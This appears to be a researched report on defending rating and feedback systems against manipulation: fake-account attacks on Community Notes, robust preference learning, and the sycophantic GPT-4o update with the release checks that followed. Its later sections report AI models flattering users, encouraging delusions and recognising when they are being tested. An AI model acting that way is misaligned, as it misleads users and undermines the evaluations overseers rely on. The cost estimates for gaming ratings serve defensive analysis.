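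## Protecting the feedback from manipulation

The records that help a developer trace an attack can also help prevent one, because many defences compare raters with each other. The developer can intervene when people open accounts, when they submit ratings, when the system combines the ratings into a score, and when a model trains on them.

### Making accounts costly and limiting their weight

The simplest defence is to make votes harder to cast. X does this for Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Contributors must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025).

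*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eligible account costs about $3 a month to maintain, the price of a cheap prepaid phone plan. Each rating costs about 5 cents in labour. Excluding labour, ten accounts cost $30 a month, or $180 if the attacker pays for the phone plans throughout the six-month wait before they qualify. The wait is a bigger obstacle than the money, because someone who wants to attack a note on this week's news has to find accounts that already qualify. Stricter checks also keep out honest people, such as those who have just joined or have the wrong kind of phone contract.

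A site can also let everyone vote but give new accounts less weight. In the earlier example, an item has 10 genuine ratings that average 3.2, and a seller adds 20 fake fives. With equal weights, the average rises to 4.4. If the fake ratings come from new accounts whose votes count a tenth as much, it rises only to (32 + 0.1 × 100)/(10 + 0.1 × 20) = 42/12 = 3.5.

This assumes that all ten genuine raters have old accounts. If half of them are new, the average is 3.7, because the discount applies to them as well. Honest new users lose nine tenths of their influence, and a site that has just opened in another country would discount almost everyone there. The discount stops attackers who use new accounts right away, but not those who prepare accounts in advance.

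Using the median instead of the average would make things worse here. Twenty of the 30 ratings are fives, so the median is 5, and 11 fakes would have been enough to produce that result. A few extreme ratings can't move a median far, but that helps only if the fakes are a minority, and on a rarely rated item it doesn't take many fakes to form a majority.

With a chat model, the developer can also cap the number of ratings each account contributes to a training set. With a cap of five, someone who wants to plant a thousand ratings needs 200 accounts. But a small minority of users gives most of the likes, so a cap may discard a lot of honest feedback from the people who use the product most.

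### Detecting coordinated raters

An attacker with many accounts usually wants to use them more than once, so their ratings tend to overlap. If two people each rate 50 notes chosen at random from 10,000, they will have 0.25 notes in common on average, so two accounts that share ten notes and agree on all of them look suspicious. Honest people choose notes that interest them, though, and two fans of the same football club may rate many of the same ones, so a detector should compare accounts with others that have similar interests.

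X looks for unusual patterns of this kind among its Community Notes raters. It can drop the suspicious ratings, or recompute a note's score without them and check whether the score changes a lot. A separate check leaves out the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that scores too low without them has to collect more ratings. Selvam and colleagues point out that these checks mainly work against people who reuse the same accounts on many notes, and are less useful against a single attack with fresh accounts.

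Even an accurate detector will flag many honest users if attackers are rare. Suppose one account in a thousand is part of a coordinated group, and a detector catches 90% of these accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a million accounts, it flags 900 attackers and 9,990 honest users, so 92% of the flagged accounts are honest. It therefore makes more sense to respond to a flag by asking for more ratings or reducing the account's weight than by banning the account.

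It is also unclear which coordinated behaviour a developer should try to stop. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) examines how fans could promote an underrepresented artist by adding one of the artist's songs to playlists they already control. In tests on a public recommender model from a major music streaming platform, the strategy largely preserved other users' recommendations, and the paper distinguishes it from typical data poisoning. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the study, describes such strategies as effective "while not necessarily being adversarial".

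A fan campaign looks much like an attack to a detector because many accounts suddenly promote the same song, though every fan may be a real person who likes it. There is still a case against the fans, since their campaign takes places in people's recommendations from other artists. A record company could also organise the same campaign with paid staff, and it may be impossible to distinguish the two from the logs alone.

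CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a less sympathetic campaign on the messaging service Telegram. The owner of a channel with over 160,000 subscribers had posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A Community Note disputing the claim was rated helpful after about three hours. The owner asked subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later X no longer displayed it. CJR found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and one other. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, but notes can also lose their helpful status without a campaign.

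A developer can avoid judging people's motives by choosing who rates what. If each note is open only to a random 1% of raters, an attacker needs about a hundred times as many accounts to get the same number of votes on it. In the cost model of Selvam and colleagues, this raises the price of ten votes from about $30 to $3,000. X uses a milder version that lets everyone rate. It computes a second score from ratings it requested from contributors, and doesn't display a note if this score differs too much from the score based on all ratings.

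This protects against organised fans and subscribers as well as fake accounts. It also takes influence away from people who seek out items to rate, including experts who look for errors in their own field. It may also delay notes until enough of the requested ratings arrive.

Developers of chat assistants can use random selection too, but inviting random users to rate their own conversations isn't enough. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* wrote the prompt that produced the false statement, so he could do the same whenever he was invited. Asking people to rate replies to other users' prompts would prevent this, but the developer would need permission to show those conversations to strangers.

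### Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes also requires support from people who usually disagree. This makes it harder for a large group with one point of view to decide the result. The published method works roughly as follows:

1. Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
2. The software models each rating as μ + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*. Here μ is a constant for the whole site, *iᵤ* measures how generous the rater is, *iₙ* is the note's quality, and *fᵤ* and *fₙ* are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line. In practice, this line usually corresponds to political orientation.
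3. It chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. Nobody tells it anyone's politics. It infers people's positions from how they rated other notes.
4. It removes raters who agree with the outcome on fewer than two thirds of the notes that it uses for this check, then fits the model again.
5. X displays a note if *iₙ* is above 0.40, *fₙ* is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes the other safeguards.

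Approval from one side increases the term *fᵤfₙ* and adds less to the quality score. The examples in this table use published settings (μ = 0.17, with penalty weights of 0.15 on *iₙ* and 0.03 on *fₙ*) and raters of average generosity whose positions are fixed.

| Positions of the ten raters | "Helpful" ratings | Quality score *iₙ* |
|---|---|---|
| All at +0.5 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Five at +0.5, five at −0.5 | 8, four from each side | 0.55 |
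| All at 0 | 10 | 0.72 |

The note with two objections passes because its support comes from both sides, even though the note with unanimous support from one side fails. That note would still fail if a hundred more people at the same position approved of it.

The third row exposes a weakness. The penalty keeps new raters' political scores close to zero until they have rated enough notes. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that the software therefore treats newcomers as politically neutral, and that neutral raters have the most influence on the quality score. A shop that discounts new accounts gives them less influence. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, which makes this weakness harder to exploit.

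### How well Community Notes works

The method's accuracy is hard to measure because there is no agreed list of which notes deserve to appear. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated notes whose quality they had set themselves. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the software published all but 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

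Real contributors rate only a tiny share of notes. When ratings were similarly sparse in the simulation, the software left around 40% or more of helpful notes unpublished in most conditions tested. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, nearly 80% of those it published were unhelpful. Without polarisation or dishonest raters, many errors were small, because the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared. The simulated raters followed the same simple model as the software. Real opinions vary in more than one way, which could cause further errors.

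Community Notes is also slow. Truong and colleagues cite an analysis of notes up to January 2025 in which only 8.3% were ever published, with an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most people who will see a post have already seen it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that, in data up to July 2024, 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared.

Community Notes is mainly short of ratings. A note effectively needs ten ratings to be rated helpful and five to be rated not helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). AI systems now write many notes. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank report on seven months of data, found that 88.8% of AI notes that received a verdict were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of human ones. But most notes of both kinds never received enough ratings for a verdict.

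*Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of notes grew by a factor of 1.59 while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore barely changed (1.59 × 0.65 = 1.03). Any defence that discards ratings, or waits for more of them, worsens the shortage of ratings per note.

### How hard Community Notes is to manipulate

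Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X's parent company, tested whether a small group could fake agreement. The group's accounts first build rating histories that place them at different points on the political spectrum, then all support the same note. The researchers simulated this on real data, without touching the live site, to estimate how many notes less than two weeks old could pass the 0.40 threshold with fewer than ten added ratings.

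| Note's current quality score | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper emphasises the 10.7% figure, but the 7.0% figure is better supported because the simulated accounts only reached positions between −0.4 and 0.4. The attack could not get the worst notes displayed, but it could get many middling ones displayed for about $30. These estimates cover only the core scoring method. X's other checks raise the cost, especially for repeated attacks, and a displayed note attracts new ratings that may remove it. Requiring support from both sides adds little protection against this attack because the accounts already appear to come from both sides.

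The researchers also found that an honest "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. With the raters' positions fixed, the software in effect fits a line to the ratings plotted against those positions, and the quality score depends on the line's height at position zero. Suppose everyone at −0.5 likes a note and someone at −1 dislikes it. The dislike makes the line steeper, which raises its height at zero and therefore the note's score.

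Suppressing notes across the whole site takes far more people. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the system broke down completely once about 12% of raters consistently marked helpful notes as unhelpful. At that share, they shifted the consensus, so the filter in step 4 no longer flagged them as unreliable. A group that targeted only notes with one political slant had to make up about 20% of raters. It cut the publication rate of those notes from about 20% to 1% and left other notes unaffected. When raters were polarised, and each mostly rated notes from their own side or mostly from the other, a group of 5% could be enough.

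The team calibrated its simulation on data from about 1.15 million raters, 12% of whom would be 138,000 accounts. At $3 each, that many accounts would cost about $415,000 a month. Controlling the whole system with fake accounts would therefore be expensive, although influencing one note is cheap. However, an attacker would not have to pay genuine partisans, and could concentrate on a small country or an unusual subject with few raters.

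### Giving more weight to reliable raters

The standard method adjusts for raters' generosity and politics, then gives everyone equal influence over the estimate of a note's quality. Goyal and colleagues replace the quality term *iₙ* with *ρᵤiₙ*, where *ρᵤ* measures how strongly a person's ratings follow the quality of notes. For example, if half the raters have a *ρ* of 0.5 and half have 1.5, weighting their ratings by *ρ* requires 20% fewer ratings for the same precision. On 45 million real ratings from 2024, the new method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard method's accuracy. It also reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks.

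Giving more weight to people whose ratings the model predicts well, as statisticians often do with precise measurements, would favour the wrong people here. Someone who approves of every note from their own side, or marks everything as helpful, is very predictable. A thoughtful person whose views don't fit on a single scale is hard to predict and would lose influence. In the real data, this kind of weighting strongly favoured people with extreme positions.

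The new method avoids that mistake, but it still measures quality by the raters' consensus, so someone who is right when most people are wrong may lose influence. New raters start with the standard weight of 1, which is fair to newcomers but gives no protection against attackers who create new accounts. An attacker could also rate honestly for months and then use the resulting weight on an important note.

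### Using cross-group agreement for likes

A feed could reward posts that get likes from people who usually disagree. This would stop a group from promoting a post because it attacks the other side. Simply asking users about their preferences did not prevent this in the Twitter audit. But posts that appeal to only one group, such as a religious minority or fans of an obscure sport, could lose reach even though nothing is wrong with them. A developer should probably limit the rule to subjects where one-sided approval is a problem.

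It is harder to use in a chat assistant, because usually only one person sees each reply, and the software can't tell whether people agree about a reply that only one person has rated. The developer could show a sample of replies to people from several groups and train the reward model on their ratings, but that feedback would come from a panel of raters rather than from spontaneous likes.

### Limiting the effect of bad ratings on training

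Some bad ratings will get past these defences, so the calculation that uses the ratings should limit the damage they do. Tournesol, a project whose contributors compare YouTube videos, gives each contributor a voting right and limits their influence in proportion to it. Adding or removing someone with voting right *w* can change the result by at most *L* × *w*, where *L* is a fixed number. *Solidago* (2022), which describes the project's scoring software, calls this property Lipschitz resilience.

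*Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that neither a weighted average nor a median has this property. If an item's only ratings are fives from its seller, its average is 5 however little those ratings count. If ten people rate an item 1 and ten rate it 5, one more vote decides which is the median, even if that vote has a weight of 0.01.

A site can limit each account's influence by starting every item with some imaginary ratings. With 20 imaginary ratings of 3.5, an account with weight *w* can change an item's average by at most 4*w*/20 = 0.2*w* on a five-point scale. The seller's 20 fake ratings at full weight would bring the earlier item to 4.0 instead of 4.4. However, this method underrates good new items. One with ten genuine ratings that average 4.8 would show only 3.9.

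Language models are much more complicated than averages, and the strongest guarantees so far apply only to simple models. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who watches a model learn and chooses each false rating in response, as could happen in a service that retrains continually on feedback. At every step, the model has a fixed probability of receiving a false example, which the attacker can choose freely within set limits. The researchers calculate an upper bound on the average damage any such attacker can do in the long run, then choose training settings that balance this bound against performance on honest data.

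The trade-off is easiest to see in a model that only estimates an average rating on a scale from −1 to 1. If honest ratings average 0.2 and attackers supply 5% of the data, all rated −1, the estimate falls by 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06, to 0.14. A penalty that pulls the estimate halfway to zero cuts the attackers' effect to 0.03, but it also cuts the honest estimate from 0.2 to 0.1. Here the penalty does more harm than the attack. A penalty can work better for a classifier, which only needs to get the sign right.

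Bose and colleagues obtained such bounds for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. Their image tests included up to 5% false data. They also tried the method on a simple reward model, which scored replies by applying a linear formula to the output of an older language model. No comparable bound exists for the preference tuning of a full chat model. A bound on average error might also fail to rule out narrow attacks like those in *LLM Hypnosis*, which barely change average error.

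Robust preference tuning covers larger models but offers weaker protection. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) mentions several methods designed for training data in which a certain share of the examples is false. Some account only for false ratings, while another also accounts for attackers altering the outputs being rated.

A simple version assumes that 10% of preference labels are reversed. If the reward model gives a probability *p* to the recorded preference, the usual penalty is −log *p*, and the robust one is −log(0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). The change reduces a label's influence on training by more than 99% when *p* = 0.001, where the model rates the label as almost certainly wrong, but by only 20% when *p* = 0.5, where it rates either preference as equally likely.

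This protects subjects that already have plenty of honest feedback, but it does little for obscure ones, where few honest ratings contradict a false claim. Honest people with unusual preferences are also at a disadvantage, because their labels look like errors.

### When raters have a reason to exaggerate

Even real people with one account each can manipulate a system by exaggerating. Suppose a developer chooses between two versions of an assistant by adding up the values that two raters give each one. Anna values version A at 0.5 and version B at 0.75, while Ben values A at 0.5 and B at 0. If both are honest, A wins 1.0 to 0.75. But if Anna pretends to dislike a feature that only A has and reports a value of 0 for A, B wins 0.75 to 0.5. She gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5.

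A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods for learning from several people's preferences are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make one such method's result almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that, with *k* raters, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/*k* of the average satisfaction that the best possible result would give, which is 0.1% for 1,000 raters.

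The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In the form used here, it says that a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. Following one person is terrible if everyone else wants the opposite, and two fixed options may both be bad. These are worst cases. Following one rater could work well if the raters mostly agree, but a developer who serves millions of people with different needs can't count on such agreement.

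A proposed compromise, the pessimistic median, estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of a reply, and chooses the model that does best under cautious assumptions about the errors in these estimates. Someone whose preference for a feature is already above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating that preference. The remaining gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more ratings, and the result approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and ratings grow.

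This requires extra assumptions, including that a developer can adjust the relevant features of the replies independently, and a lot of data. One part of the error bound grows with *k*√(*d*/*n*), where *k* is the number of people, *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of ratings per person. With 100 people and 10 features, *n* has to be well above 100,000 for this part to be small, ignoring constants. That is unrealistic for users who press a heart once in a thousand messages, though the actual error could be smaller than the bound. The median protects against real people who exaggerate, but someone with enough fake accounts can still control it.

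### What each defence leaves open

The table compares the defences with the four places where a signal can fail.

| Defence | Genuine likes don't match what serves people | Recorded likes don't reflect genuine users | Reward model predicts likes badly | System changes the people who rate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly accounts, lower weights and caps | No | Makes fakes more expensive | No | No |
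| Detecting coordination | No | Catches reused accounts | No | No |
| Choosing raters at random | No | Stops attackers from choosing what to rate | Partly, if it adds ratings for neglected outputs | No |
| Agreement across groups | Partly, by discounting one-sided approval | Makes fake consensus harder | No | No |
| Limits on influence in training | No | Limits the damage | Partly, by reducing the effect of mistaken labels | No |
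| Strategyproof learning | No | Discourages exaggeration by real raters | No | No |

Almost all the protection is in one column. Requiring agreement across groups goes a little further, because it can filter out a post that people like only for insulting their opponents, though not something that both sides like for a bad reason. Flattery appealed to all kinds of people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so a flattering reply could win honest, uncoordinated approval from real people in every group.

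## Deciding on a release when the ratings look good

People can sincerely prefer a worse assistant, so a developer needs evidence besides ratings before a release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without enough of this evidence, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Two OpenAI reports and a newspaper investigation describe what happened, and none mentions manipulation by outsiders.

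### What went into the GPT-4o update

OpenAI improves ChatGPT by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in one model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

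Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI said in its early assessment that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback likely amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. OpenAI did not blame the thumbs ratings alone.

Changes that are harmless individually can easily cause harm together. Suppose a flattering reply scores 2 points lower than a plain one on the main reward and 3 points higher on user feedback. With 70% of the weight on the main reward and 30% on user feedback, flattery changes the total score by −1.4 + 0.9 = −0.5, so training discourages it. Moving 8 percentage points of weight to user feedback changes the net effect to −0.1. A second such move changes it to +0.3, and training now encourages flattery. Leaving out either change would prevent this, so neither is the sole cause.

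Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) are more definite about the cause in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, and report that the company's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

### Why OpenAI launched it

In offline tests, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of prompts covering subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In small A/B tests, people seemed to like the new model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were also more likely to return to it daily.

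The experts who try out each model by hand were less satisfied, and some said it felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

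None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against some testers' unease. It went with the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
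| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended; late that night, changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first report |
| Friday 2 May | Published its second report |

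Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

### Why the A/B test looked good

An A/B test that counts likes can't reveal a failure caused by rewarding likes. If training makes a model collect more likes, the test will show the increase regardless of how the model got them.

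Suppose a developer compares two versions of an assistant on 100,000 replies each. In a fifth of the chats, the user believes something false. Users like 1% of replies that correct them and 4% of replies that agree with them. The old version corrects the mistake in 80% of these chats and the new one in 40%. In all other chats, the two versions perform equally well. The developer also has fact-checkers grade a random sample of replies.

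| Invented results | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Likes when the user is mistaken | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Accurate replies when the user is mistaken | 80% | 40% |
| Likes in other chats | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Accurate replies in other chats | 90% | 90% |
| Likes overall | 1.92% | 2.16% |
| Accurate replies overall | 88% | 80% |

Likes rise by an eighth, from 1,920 to 2,160, far more than chance would explain. A test with ten times as many users would only make the developer more confident in the wrong version. The fall in accuracy is much easier to detect, requiring about 330 graded replies from each version for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

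Random assignment worked perfectly in this example, so the developer can keep the experiment and measure a second outcome. Return visits would be a poor choice, since the flattering GPT-4o apparently did better on those too.

### A measure that training did not reward

The extra outcome has to be something training didn't reward, or it may have the same problem as likes. For example, Meta proposed using predicted hearts as one release check, but they can't serve as the extra outcome for a model trained on hearts. Graders can instead check facts, or judge whether the assistant corrected a mistake in the user's message.

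A measure stops being independent once a developer trains on it. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These results are good evidence of improvement, but if the same automated grader supplied both the reward and the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognises. Human graders who played no part in the training could check this on a few hundred replies.

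A developer can also write new tests after training has finished, as OpenAI did for some of the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The same document describes a way to test a new model on real conversations without exposing anyone to it. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the old and new models each write a replacement. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for the old model and 34 times for the new one. A developer worried about flattery could do the same with chats in which people had proposed a bad idea, but this method can't show how a user would respond to the new reply or how the conversation would then develop.

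Such tests find only the failures that somebody thought to look for. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In the coding simulation, OpenAI found signs of such recognition in the new model's written reasoning on 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for the old model. Grading a random sample of replies from a live A/B test avoids this problem, but exposes some users to the bad replies.

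### A limit fixed before the results

Good ratings make it tempting to explain away a bad result on another measure. A developer can guard against this by deciding beforehand how much worse a new version may score on that measure, such as a drop of no more than two percentage points in accuracy.

The rule should require evidence that the version is within the limit. If it only blocks versions with a statistically significant decline, a bad version is easier to launch when the test is small. With 330 graded replies per version and accuracy near 88%, the margin of error on the difference is about five points, so a version with a real fall of three points would usually pass. Ruling out a two-point fall takes about 4,100 graded replies per version, assuming that accuracy hasn't changed and the developer wants an 80% chance of ruling it out.

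The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. If each version is allowed to be two points worse than the last, five releases can lose ten points without breaking the rule. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and the version it restored was already too flattering, so comparing the new version only with the previous one would have understated the problem.

Any limit is somewhat arbitrary, and if there are many, even a good version will often fail one by chance. The developer therefore has to say in advance which measures can block a launch and what further evidence can overturn a failure.

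In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to launch an updated GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ChatGPT users. In tests with simulated users, it did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it was to replace. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the company saw no increase in undesirable responses in its online experiment and launched the model, and that it would keep monitoring to investigate the discrepancy. This was a better basis for a launch than in 2025, because the experiment counted undesirable responses and didn't rely on likes. The tests with simulated users also used deliberately difficult conversations that don't represent ordinary use.

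Rare failures are hard to find in an online experiment. If one reply in 10,000 is undesirable, detecting a 50% increase in that rate takes about 780,000 replies from each version. Finding no increase is reassuring only if the experiment was large enough to detect one that would matter.

### Testers who can block a launch

Expert testers can notice a problem that nobody has written a test for, as some did with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew. OpenAI then committed to blocking launches when such judgments indicate a problem with a model's behaviour, even if A/B tests look good.

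Testers are often unsure what they have noticed. The AI newsletter Interconnects says of odd models that "it can be very hard to pick up on just what is off", and calls relying on qualitative judgment risky. Giving testers an absolute veto would also stop many good releases. If a tenth of new versions are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones, they would object to 35% of all versions. Only 23% of those would be bad.

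It is more sensible to let testers delay the release briefly and use the time to test what worries them. If a model seems too eager to please, someone can write 200 messages that each contain a bad plan or a false claim, and have people compare the old and new models' replies without knowing which is which. The launch should stay blocked until the results are in, because otherwise the developer will usually release the model to meet a deadline, despite the testers' objection.

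OpenAI also planned to let interested users try some models before release and comment on them. Such volunteers may be useful because they pay attention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that people in the A/B tests had liked the April model, but ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about the flattery right away. Volunteers aren't typical users, though, so their comments are better for finding problems than for estimating how common those problems are.

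### A group that stays on the old version

A few days of hands-on testing can't reveal effects that take months to appear. In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

A developer can measure this with the same long-running comparison group it uses to detect changes in users' taste. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a group of one in a thousand would have included 500,000 people. If 50,000 of them and 50,000 users of the new version had answered a survey, OpenAI could have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. A small company could detect only large effects.

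How often people return can also be a misleading measure of long-term satisfaction. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The study doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may use chatbots more. Still, the result is a good reason for developers to ask users about their lives and whether the assistant's advice worked out, in addition to counting their visits.

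This method can't prevent a bad launch, because the results arrive months later. It also denies some people improvements, and would be wrong if the old version had a known safety problem. A developer should let the group on the old version receive urgent fixes, even though this makes the comparison less clean.

### A tested way back

Some bad versions will get through, so the developer has to be able to withdraw them quickly. Changing the system prompt was OpenAI's fastest remedy, but the company notes that such changes affect a model's output less than further training does. Fully restoring the previous version took a day because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

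Rehearsing a withdrawal can shorten that time. The developer needs a working copy of the old model, software that still runs with it, and someone on duty at weekends with the authority to switch back. It should also keep several older versions with known test results, since the most recent of them may share the fault. A slower release would also reduce the harm. Giving a version to 5% of users for a week exposes far fewer people than giving it to everyone within two days, as OpenAI did, although improvements then arrive later.

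Switching back doesn't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. It also leaves the ratings from the bad version in the logs. A new reward model trained on those ratings will learn from a few days when flattery was unusually common and many people liked it. The developer should keep these ratings out of training, but they are worth studying to see which flattering replies people rewarded.

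### What has changed since

Tests for sycophancy have become more common. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models of late 2025 scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on sycophancy and a comparison with other companies' models. OpenAI's 2026 system cards include tests in which a simulated user talks to the model at length about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

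Two outside studies have also found progress, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. In one, researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. In the other, the non-profit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

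Even a low failure rate can matter, because people have long conversations. OpenAI told the Journal that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. If failures were independent, a conversation with 50 such responses would have a 39% chance of containing at least one failure. The real chance is probably lower, because failures are likely to cluster in a few conversations and the simulated users are deliberately difficult.

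TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* reports that researchers at UNESCO and University College London found that many models recall facts about climate change well but quickly abandon them when a user objects. In the journalist's informal test, ChatGPT mostly held to the scientific consensus, but apologised for being too defensive when he appealed for sympathy.

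Companies still train AI systems on people's reactions. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the software that chooses which GPT-5 model answers a question learns from when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. It's unclear from this whether thumbs ratings are still used to reward the chat model itself. In 2026, Cursor described training its programming model on user reactions, and Meta described doing the same, more cautiously, for its AI characters.

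Return visits also remain a business goal. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people come back because that shows ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A growth target gives a team a reason to choose the version that people return to most, even though it isn't a training reward.

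OpenAI also uses negative feedback in a way that doesn't reward the model for pleasing people. It collects conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error, and checks whether a new model makes any error in them or repeats the reported one. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison requires new answers from both models, since the original answers were selected for being wrong. Users can only report errors they notice, so the collection will contain few of the false claims that people were glad to hear.
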